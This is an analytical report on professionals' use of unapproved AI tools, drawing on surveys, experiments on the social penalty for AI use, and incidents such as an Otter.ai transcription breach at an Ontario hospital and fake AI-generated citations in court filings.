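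One in ten respondents to Wolters Kluwer's survey, about 52 people, said they had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care. Some of them must have been administrators, because only 15% of the 256 providers, about 38 people, had used an unapproved tool at all. Some administrators had clinical backgrounds, which may explain their answers. Even so, the one-in-ten figure is not the share of doctors who use an unapproved chatbot to treat patients.

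These surveys suggest that about one in six US health workers had used an unapproved tool by the end of 2025. The true share could be higher because people may not admit to breaking rules, and it may have risen since then as AI use has grown. Some respondents may have been unsure which tools their employer had approved, since 21% of providers did not agree that their organisation communicated its AI policies clearly.

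### The reasons people give

Almost half of the unapproved users in the Wolters Kluwer survey said they wanted to work faster. One in three said that they had no approved tool or that the approved one could not do what they needed. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the providers and 10% of the administrators. These percentages come from only about 88 unapproved users, and the 26% of providers is about ten people.

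A doctor who cites speed may mean that ChatGPT is faster than the hospital's approved chatbot, or only that it is faster than writing the letter herself. The one in three who lacked a suitable tool, about 6% of everyone surveyed, are closer to being displaced users, though some of them might have used an unapproved tool whatever the hospital offered.

People mostly report using unapproved AI for tasks that any general chatbot can do. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews industry surveys, lists drafting, summarising, coding and data analysis among the main uses.

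The Swedish physicians gave fuller accounts of their reasons. Petersson and colleagues collected these accounts in December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT came out, and published them in July 2026. They asked doctors who already used some kind of AI how it had changed their work and what had influenced their decision to use it, and were surprised to find doctors describing unapproved tools. The survey cannot show how common unapproved use was, because it excluded doctors who did not use AI and had no question about whether a tool was approved.

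One doctor used ChatGPT to turn complex radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Another entered a patient's history, findings and test results, without identifying details, and got a list of possible diagnoses. A third used it for symptoms that were hard to interpret, and found that it worked better in English than in Swedish. Several had programmed their own tools. The doctors also wanted features they lacked, such as an overview of a patient's medication and automatic reminders about tests. None of them said whether a better tool would have to be formally approved.

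Petersson and colleagues warn that restrictive policies may increase informal use of AI. This is a reasonable inference, since the doctors they studied found their official systems inadequate. But it comes from a theory about how professionals handle conflicting demands, and the study did not compare doctors under strict and lenient rules.

### What happens under a ban

The best evidence on employers' policies comes from a Danish survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The workers came from 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and legal professionals but no doctors or nurses. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots, 21% said their employer allowed it, and 6% said their employer prohibited it. The rest said there was no policy or that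 they didn't know of one.

Workers under a ban were about a third as likely as usual to use a chatbot for work. About 60% of all the workers had done so, which implies roughly 20% of those under a ban. Most workers seem to obey a ban, but a substantial minority do not.

The 20% could be too high because the survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, which includes anyone who tried ChatGPT before their employer banned it or in a previous job. It could also be too low, because workers under a ban have more reason to deny using one. Employers that ban chatbots may also differ from those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation, but a law firm with unusually sensitive cases may be more likely to ban chatbots and may also employ more cautious lawyers.

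An earlier round of the research also suggests that restrictions stop many people. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), workers named employers' restrictions and a need for training as the main barriers to using ChatGPT. Restrictions would not be much of a barrier if most people used ChatGPT on their phones instead.

A Norwegian study comes closest to an experiment on bans. According to Urban (2024), in *Featured in The Economist*, Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson surveyed 486 students using hypothetical situations. Men used ChatGPT more than women, and Humlum and Vestergaard report that this gap came largely from men who would keep using it when it was explicitly banned. The Danish workers showed a similar pattern, and about 80% of the usual gap between men and women remained under a ban. A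 student's answer about an imaginary course is only a rough guide to what a nurse would do at work, where she could lose her job.

Some people have much stronger reasons than others to ignore a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose companies prohibited generative AI. Some used it secretly. One participant said that checking a chat message during a meeting meant pressing a series of keys while everyone waited. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" when they seemed to be using AI responsibly. These interviews show that some people keep using AI despite a ban, but they can't show how many.

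Samsung's 2023 ban on generative AI tools, often cited as a warning, provides little evidence about whether bans push employees to unapproved AI. The company imposed it after employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, so the ban cannot have caused the upload. It covered company devices and internal networks, which left staff free to open a chatbot on their own phones. Later that year, Samsung announced its own language model, Gauss. No public figures show how many employees used chatbots on their phones in the meantime, or how many stopped once they had Gauss.

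*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a mathematical model in which banning personal AI tools leaves almost as much risk as doing nothing. The result depends on how many people the model assumes will obey the ban. If the Danish figures are roughly right, assuming that most people ignore a ban is too pessimistic.

### What happens when an employer supplies a tool

Overall AI use is higher where workers have approved tools. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports how AI use in the same Danish survey varied with three things an employer might do.

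| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Supplied a chatbot | 57% |
| Offered training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| Supplied a chatbot, offered training and encouraged use | 93% |

Humlum and Vestergaard treat these figures as descriptive, because employers may encourage chatbots when staff are already keen on them. However, within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained very little about which employers encouraged chatbots. Otherwise similar employers made different choices, which makes it more plausible that encouragement itself affected use.

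The fourth row shows that a lot of unsupervised use has nothing to do with bans. An employer that encourages chatbots without supplying one sends its staff to public tools and usually has no record of what they type. About 39% of the Danish firms that encouraged use had no chatbot of their own. If workers were spread evenly across these firms, about 13% of all workers in the survey used public chatbots with their employer's encouragement, compared with little more than 1% who used one despite a ban. The 13% figure is probably somewhat too high, because larger firms were more likely to buy a chatbot, but it would have to be ten times too high for use despite a ban to be as common.

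The Danish survey does not show whether workers who get an approved chatbot give up their personal accounts. Network data can show this, but the available figures come from Netskope, which sells software that monitors and blocks AI use. In its customers' traffic, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over a year, while the share on employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62% (*Cloud and Threat Report*, 2026).

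The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, but their number rose because the average number of AI users per organisation tripled. An organisation that began with 100 AI users would have had 78 using personal accounts. A year later it would have had 141 out of 300, an increase of about 80%. The data also don't isolate the effect of approved tools, because Netskope averaged over customers that bought one and customers that did not. They would not include traffic on a phone's mobile connection either.

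Black Book's survey gives a more direct but weak comparison. Front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use unapproved AI every week. If half of the 136 staff worked at such organisations, the rates would be about 32% there and 46% elsewhere, a gap that could be due to chance. "Mature governance" could also mean a good approved tool, a strict ban or both, so the result does not show which of them works.

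After an Irish hospital gave its junior doctors an approved app, they mostly kept using WhatsApp. An official tool does not necessarily replace the unofficial one, and a hospital that buys a chatbot worse than the free version of ChatGPT should expect its staff to keep using ChatGPT.

### Less use in total, more of it out of sight

A ban or refusal can reduce total AI use while increasing unsupervised use. The next table combines the Danish figures with Netskope's 47% to roughly estimate AI use among 100 workers under three policies.

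| Employer's policy | Use a chatbot | Use one outside the employer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a chatbot and does nothing else | 57 | About 27 |
| Supplies nothing | 41 | 41 |
| Bans chatbots | About 20 | About 20 |

An employer that decides against buying a chatbot and does nothing else ends up with 16 fewer users than if it had bought one, but 14 more users outside its system. That increase is the displacement some people warn about. A ban, by contrast, leaves fewer users both inside and outside the system.

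These results depend heavily on how many people keep a personal account after their employer supplies a chatbot. A ban would produce more outside use than an approved tool if fewer than about 35% kept one, and having no tool would do so if fewer than about 72% did. So the claim that missing tools increase unsupervised use is fairly safe, but the claim that bans increase it could easily be wrong.

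A ban can push some workers to outside AI tools even when it reduces outside use overall. In the first row, 30 workers use only the employer's chatbot. After a ban, five of them might switch to AI on their phones, while 12 of the 27 workers already using personal accounts might stop. The number of outside users would fall by seven, so a survey that only counts users before and after the ban would miss the five who switched.

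If the employer also encouraged and trained workers to use the tool, 93 of the 100 would use a chatbot. If 47% of them had personal accounts, about 44 would be using AI outside the employer's system, slightly more than if the employer had done nothing. Training might persuade more of them to stay with the approved tool, but neither data set shows that.

The table is only an illustration. It applies a figure from one vendor's customers to Danish office workers and teachers, and treats everyone who has ever used a chatbot as a current user. Hospital staff may also fear a breach of confidentiality more than office workers do.

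### Whether professional resistance has the same effect

Almost all of this evidence concerns employers that banned chatbots or never supplied one. The published survey results don't show whether a union, colleagues or a professional body had kept a tool out. Samsung banned chatbots to protect its code. The early Danish restrictions reflected worries about confidential data and inaccurate answers, and in late 2024 bans persisted in some jobs that required high factual accuracy, such as legal work. Lawyers may have raised the concern about accuracy themselves, so some of these bans may have begun as professional resistance, but nobody has counted how many.

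A successful professional refusal probably has an effect closer to the second row of the table than the third. A union that persuades a hospital not to buy a chatbot may not have persuaded it to ban chatbots on phones. If the hospital neither buys nor bans them, its staff are in the same position as the Danish workers whose employers supplied nothing, and more of them may use AI without the hospital's knowledge than would under a ban.

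Many objections don't keep a tool out. Most of the contract terms that nurses won in 2026 still let the hospital install the product. Suppose that objections block one in four of the chatbots that hospitals would otherwise have bought, and that each missing chatbot adds 14 users of outside chatbots per 100 staff. The average objection would then add 3.5 per 100. A veto like the one at Mission Hospital could have a larger effect, but only if nurses used it against a tool that staff wanted and could replace with an outside one.

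The people who resist AI are probably mostly different from those who use it without approval, although none of these surveys asked the same people about both. In Denmark, chatbot users tended to be younger, less experienced and male. Among the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced ones relied less on AI advice. Job loss is a major concern for unions, but only 10% of Danish workers in the 2023 survey cited fear of being replaced as a reason for avoiding ChatGPT, according to Chicago Booth.

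The people who resist AI tools and the people who use unapproved ones overlap somewhat. The unapproved users in the Wolters Kluwer survey who said the approved tool lacked functions they needed had, in effect, rejected one AI product and chosen another. The Swedish physicians all used AI at work, but some wanted it evaluated before hospitals officially introduced it. One feared that younger colleagues would depend on it and never develop their own clinical experience. A doctor with these views could consistently oppose her hospital's purchase of a chatbot and still ask ChatGPT about a rare disease if she trusted herself, but not all her colleagues, to spot a bad answer.

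If the people who object to an AI tool and the people who turn to unapproved AI are mostly different, a refusal drives unapproved use mainly by denying the tool to colleagues who wanted it. Researchers who asked only the objectors about AI use on their own phones would find little unapproved use, even if it was common among those colleagues.

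## Does colleagues' disapproval make professionals hide their AI use?

If a doctor's colleagues think less of doctors who rely on AI, she may keep using a chatbot but stop mentioning it, even if the hospital has approved it. Resistance could therefore lead professionals to hide their AI use without any ban or refusal. Experiments show fairly clearly that people look down on AI users, and that AI users expect this. There is much less evidence on whether professionals respond by hiding their use.

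### How colleagues judge an AI user

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American health system, to read about a doctor who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three randomly assigned versions. The patient and the recommendation were the same in all three, but the doctor's use of generative AI differed.

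| How the doctor used AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 7) | Quality of the patient's experience (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main aid to the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The drop in the clinical skill rating from 5.93 to 3.79 is very large, about one and a half standard deviations. But the invitation went to about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Participants responded in August and September 2024, when doubts about a doctor who relied on a chatbot were more reasonable than they are now. The experiment also had no version in which the doctor consulted a colleague or a guideline, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the doctor needing any help.

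*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

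In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 software engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed the writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

All of these participants were judging strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker among people who know each other. A surgeon who has worked with an anaesthetist for ten years has better evidence of the anaesthetist's skill than one use of ChatGPT.

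### What softens the penalty

Using AI as a check removed a little over half of the fall in the doctor's skill rating. This gives doctors a reason to form their own view before they open the chatbot. Yang and colleagues think that forming a view first may also guard against confirmation bias.

The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. In the last experiment by Reif and colleagues, participants judged candidates for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital tasks, the penalty disappeared, and participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to the work. Doctors may therefore mind less if a colleague uses AI to draft letters than to diagnose patients, though the experiment didn't include judgments of doctors.

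People who use AI are more forgiving of others who use it. In a hiring experiment, Reif and colleagues told 1,718 participants that their pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. If the professionals who resist AI are mostly non-users, they are probably harsher than average on colleagues who use it. But a nurse can demand tests of a sepsis model without thinking less of a colleague who uses ChatGPT. None of these experiments measured whether objections from a union or committee increase the stigma.

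The stigma would probably persist even if organised resistance ended. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people lost trust in someone who disclosed AI use, regardless of how the disclosure was worded or whether it was voluntary. They also found that the loss was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

### Colleagues, clients and patients

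Much of the research on disclosure measures the reactions of people other than colleagues. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports three results from Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

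Patients react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Newspaper readers may be more tolerant, since *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that only some disclosures of AI use in news writing lowered readers' trust.

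A doctor who hides her chatbot use from patients can still get a second opinion on what it wrote, as long as she tells her colleagues. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues about AI use but not clients.

### Do people hide it?

In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and more replaceable, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where the researchers work, says on its page for a podcast about the research that the social penalty for using AI can cause employees to hide it. That claim goes further than the experiment, which measured what people said they would do in an imagined job.

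More than half of the workers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey said they had avoided revealing AI use, but that figure doesn't show whose reaction they feared. For *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026) asked 564 consultants and other professional-service employees in Türkiye about their reasons. Anxiety about disclosure and fear of looking less competent were the strongest predictors of hidden use. Employees with adequate official tools hid their AI use less.

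This is some of the most direct evidence that the expected penalty matters, but it comes from a single survey and can't show cause. Someone who has hidden AI use for a year may be anxious about disclosure because they now have more to confess. Mizrak and colleagues also define hidden use as concealment from supervisors, colleagues or clients, so the result isn't specific to colleagues.

Interviews show some people hiding their AI use from colleagues in particular. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in fields including law, software and management, none of whose employers had banned AI. One woman avoided the subject with older colleagues who looked down on generative AI. Another participant fixed a colleague's spreadsheet formula with AI and didn't tell her he had used it. He said "she thought I was a genius",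 and he seems to have been enjoying the credit more than avoiding disapproval. Others kept quiet because their employer's policy was still a draft, or because they thought their colleagues would find the subject boring.

Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs out of embarrassment when a professor was near. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2024) surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but their answers about their peers suggested that about 90% did. As KQED points out, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. Students also have a reason to hide AI use that most professionals lack, because an instructor may treat it as cheating.

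Some concealment that might look like shame comes from fear of employers, which kinder colleagues would not remove. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, five of the eight blind and low-vision software professionals whose companies prohibited generative AI admitted using it secretly. One participant at a company that allowed approved models described their use only vaguely, for fear that details would lead to restrictions. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Deloitte's finding that many workers are secretive because they worry that managers will think AI can do their jobs.

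Some workplaces instead pressure people to show that they use AI. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them. A doctor in a hospital that promotes AI could boast to her manager about using it but keep quiet about it with her peers.

Together, these studies make it likely that colleagues' disapproval causes some concealment, but they don't show how much. They include good evidence of the penalty for doctors, but none on how many doctors hide their AI use from one another.

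### Less use when someone is watching

A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) gives better evidence on what people do when others can see their AI use. 450 American freelancers each sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "dog" or "truck". They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. An HR specialist would score their work, and the best workers had a better chance of a second job at double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

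Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the specialist could not see it and in 26.2% when the specialist could. They switched less often when the specialist could see even though Almog had told them that the specialist would score them on their likely accuracy at the same task with the same AI. Also telling them that the specialist already knew they had good records made no difference.

The workers seem to have mainly feared looking unsure of their own judgment. Almog let them choose one strength for the firm to praise in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their judgment rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when they expected the feedback to reveal how much they had used AI. They were right to expect a penalty from their peers. Some of them, whom Almog paid to rate other workers' records, marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong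 answer.

These workers could not hide their AI use, so they gave up about one in seven of their switches. If a doctor's department can see how often she uses the hospital's chatbot, the same worry gives her a reason to use one on her phone, which her department can't see. Disapproval would then have driven her to an unsupervised tool even though an approved one was available. But this is an inference from freelancers who wanted to impress a possible employer, and colleagues have less power over a doctor's pay than an employer has over a freelancer's.

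### What hiding costs

A doctor who hides her AI use from colleagues may still be supervised. If she uses the hospital's own chatbot and the hospital reviews its logs, someone can still find a bad answer. Oversight is weakest when she hides her use from colleagues and uses a private account, because then neither they nor the hospital know about it.

Colleagues can help check AI-assisted work if they know AI was used. One woman interviewed by Xia et al. used AI for most of her work and went over it with her supervisor, who was not keen on AI. An accountant confirmed AI answers with colleagues. Neither could have asked for this kind of check while pretending to have done the work alone.

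AI-assisted work can also burden the people who receive it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Readers who know that a chatbot drafted a letter can look for invented details, but knowing may also make them too suspicious. The skill rating in the Johns Hopkins experiment included a question on whether the drug recommendation was appropriate, so clinicians probably judged an identical recommendation less appropriate because AI was involved.

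Concealment can also make a tool look safer than it is. Suppose doctors draft 1,000 letters with AI, and staff later find serious errors in 20 of them. If the doctors disclose their AI use for a random 300 letters, the hospital will link about six errors to AI. That gives the correct error rate of 2%, but patterns are harder to spot in six errors than in 20. If doctors are less willing to disclose AI use after an error, the hospital may link only two errors to AI among the 300 disclosed letters, and the error rate will appear to be about 0.7%.

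Colleagues' enthusiasm for AI can also keep errors hidden. One lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would not tell colleagues about a failed attempt to use AI because they were too fond of it to listen to criticism.

Disclosing AI use is often against a professional's own interest. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, people who stay silent and are found out lose even more trust than those who disclose. But if they lose one and a half times as much, silence still loses less trust on average when the chance of being found out is below two in three. A doctor who edits a chatbot's draft at home could reasonably think her chance is far lower.

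### Does disapproval make people more careful?

Disapproval might do some good, because a doctor who expects colleagues to look down on AI-written notes may use AI only when she needs it and check what it writes. The interviews by Xia and colleagues offer some support for this. One woman who wrote bids for contracts teased colleagues when she recognised text they had pasted from ChatGPT, and used those cases to argue for more thought about when to rely on it. A marketing worker always read ChatGPT's output and added her own touches before passing it on.

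Some of this editing only hides the use of AI. A lecturer removed words such as "delves" and "leverage" from his drafts because he knew universities treat them as signs of AI. Such edits make a text look more human without making it more accurate, and they remove clues that might have prompted a reader to check it.

Almog's experiment tested the idea more directly and found evidence against it. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, a loss of roughly 63 correct answers for every 100 switches they gave up. Almog calculated that rejecting the same number of recommendations at random would have caused a similar loss.

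The AI in that experiment was right 85% of the time, and no worker was as accurate without it. If the AI had been less accurate, workers could have done better by using it less. The specialist also saw only how often workers switched, and so couldn't tell a careful worker from a careless one if both had the same accuracy and number of switches. The milder ratings for AI used as a check suggest that colleagues who can see how a doctor checked an answer might encourage better habits, but only if the doctor tells them she used AI.

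## How dangerous is AI use outside the formal channel?

A doctor who asks a chatbot on her phone instead of her hospital's chatbot may get the same answer or a better one, but she loses any safeguards the hospital provides with its own. The evidence on how much harm this causes consists mostly of single incidents, official warnings, and error counts that lack the totals needed to calculate a rate.

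### What an employer adds

| Safeguard | Approved tool | Private account | Common gap in the formal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The employer assesses safety first | The user tries it and sees | The employer may rely on the supplier's word |
| Privacy terms | The employer can negotiate a contract | The user accepts standard terms | Staff can still enter more than they should |
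| Logs | The employer can keep and review them | Only the user and the vendor have them | Some employers keep none, or never read them |
| Second reader | The employer can require one | Only if the user tells somebody | The user is often the only checker |
| Incident reporting | Staff can report a fault freely | Reporting a fault may mean admitting to a breach of the rules | Reporting schemes for AI errors are new |

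England has rules for AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors in south-east England, a practice must assess a scribe's clinical safety and its handling of personal data before using it, and a trained clinical safety officer must oversee it. But SSLMCs thinks it unrealistic for every practice to appoint such an officer. Many of the regional NHS boards that could help cannot yet do so consistently, and a practice without their help is still responsible. Some small practices may therefore check a scribe little more carefully than a doctor checks an app on her phone.

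NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers. The suppliers certify themselves, and the local organisation has to check their claims.

Even approved AI use often lacks a second reader. NHS England makes the user responsible for reviewing what an AI scribe writes, so a doctor working alone checks her own note whether or not anyone approved the software. She is equally prone to automation bias in both cases.

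Approval matters more after something goes wrong. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, asks hospital boards to secure contractual rights to audit a scribe and to manage changes to it, including updates to the underlying model. A doctor with her own subscription has no such rights, and the vendor can change the model without asking her. Many boards may not yet be doing what the letter asks, though.

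Reporting of AI errors is at an early stage even for approved products. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates patient safety, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors only in August 2026, and called for more data on them (ECRI, 2026). In November it was still looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

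### The note-taker at the hospital rounds

On September 23, 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, a regular discussion of patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a commercial transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The doctors discussed seven patients by name, with their diagnoses and treatment. The software then emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript.

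The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, explains that he had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and that the organiser never removed him from the invitation. The invitation stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the software found the meeting link in the calendar and joined without him. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the software as his AI agent, attending in his place.

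The hospital cancelled the software's invitation and told everyone on the list to delete the email. Fifty-three of the 65 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. On December 17, almost three months after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the regulator and wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

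When the regulator wrote in October 2025, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted anything. The regulator thought the hospital should have asked the company directly instead of relying on the account holder. With an approved scribe, the hospital would have been the customer and could have required deletion by contract. The patients would have lost their privacy even if the recording had been completely accurate.

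The case is weak evidence about resistance, because the doctor no longer worked at the hospital and nothing suggests that anyone's refusal led him to use Otter.ai. Two of the failures, an old invitation list and a personal email address, were ordinary. The hospital has since blocked such tools on its own network, but that would probably not have stopped software that joined from outside. The virtual lobby the regulator suggested, where the host admits each participant by hand, would have been more likely to stop it.

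The hospital found out because Otter.ai emailed everyone the transcript. If the software had emailed only its user, it might have kept recording rounds for months.

### Invented cases in court

AI errors are unusually easy to see in court, because a lawyer's filing goes to an opponent who gains by finding a mistake and a judge who can look up every case it cites. The patient and family doctor who receive a discharge letter usually have no reason to doubt an invented detail in it.

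Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, which are falsehoods made up by AI models. Most often, these are citations of cases that do not exist. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of new cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

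Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). These people have no firm, and therefore no formal channel to bypass. A similar collection for the United Kingdom, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 entries in October. By his provisional count in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% concern people without a lawyer and 18% lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors.

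Charlotin's total cannot give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 500,000, his cases would amount to roughly one in 200. If there were 20 million, they would be fewer than one in 8,000. The number of errors is uncertain too. By its own rules, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a colleague caught before filing. It would also miss many of the subtler mistakes Hicks describes, such as arguments that hurt the client.

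Comparing the error rates of approved and private tools would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with each. If lawyers used private chatbots for 80% of their AI-assisted filings, and those chatbots caused 70% of the fake citations, the approved tools would have the higher error rate.

The cases do show that errors also come from products firms buy. Social Science Space analysed incidents up to December 2025 and found that most decisions did not identify the model, but those that did named ChatGPT and the AI tools of the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The same research found that GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. That favours the specialist tools, but newer models have since replaced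 the ones tested, and the tests did not include lawyers checking the output.

### A ban and a training programme

A partner at the law firm Goldberg Segalla used ChatGPT on a motion for the Chicago Housing Authority, even though the firm had banned AI. The authority was challenging a $24 million verdict over lead paint, and the motion cited an Illinois Supreme Court case that did not exist. According to Above the Law's *Partner Who Wrote About AI Ethics, Fired For Citing Fake AI Cases*, the partner said she had not thought ChatGPT could invent a case. Three other lawyers at the firm and the client's own counsel reviewed the draft without noticing the fake citation.

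The firm fired her. A judge later ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the motion to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

Above the Law argues that blanket bans encourage lawyers to use AI anyway. One incident can't establish that, since a firm whose lawyers obey a ban doesn't make the news. The ban could also have done harm by giving the partner a reason not to tell her reviewers that the case came from ChatGPT. The published accounts don't show whether she told them.

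Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, required lawyers to finish two training modules before using AI, and tracked completion. In the training, lawyers were told to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. In April 2026 the firm nonetheless apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion containing hallucinated material. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that nobody had followed the AI policy, that the firm's ordinary review of citations missed the errors, and that opposing lawyers found them. The firm did not name the tool in its letter, so the failure may have happened inside or outside the formal channel.

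Second readers at both firms missed the errors, although a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. Hospital staff would have more trouble catching a colleague's chatbot mistakes, because a wrong diagnosis is seldom as easy to check.

Some AI use also falls outside any policy on chatbots. A search engine may put an AI answer above the links, so a professional can now use AI without intending to. In November 2026 the Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

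### Official warnings and the cost of breaches

NHS England warned trusts and family doctors about unapproved AI scribes in a June 2025 letter. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, ordered them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). The trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using such a product. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes the letter as saying that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice".

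The quoted passages don't give the number of users or describe any injured patient. They also concern suppliers that were approaching NHS organisations openly, so managers must have approved some of this use, even though it was non-compliant.

The compliance rules have also changed. In June 2025 NHS England required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device status. The joint letter of July 2026 confirmed that some products that only transcribe and summarise are not medical devices. A scribe that broke the rules in 2025 because it lacked that status might have met them a year later, unchanged, if it passed the safety and data checks. Lack of approval is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a scribe is.

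ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the patient during surgery, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said they could. Following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns.

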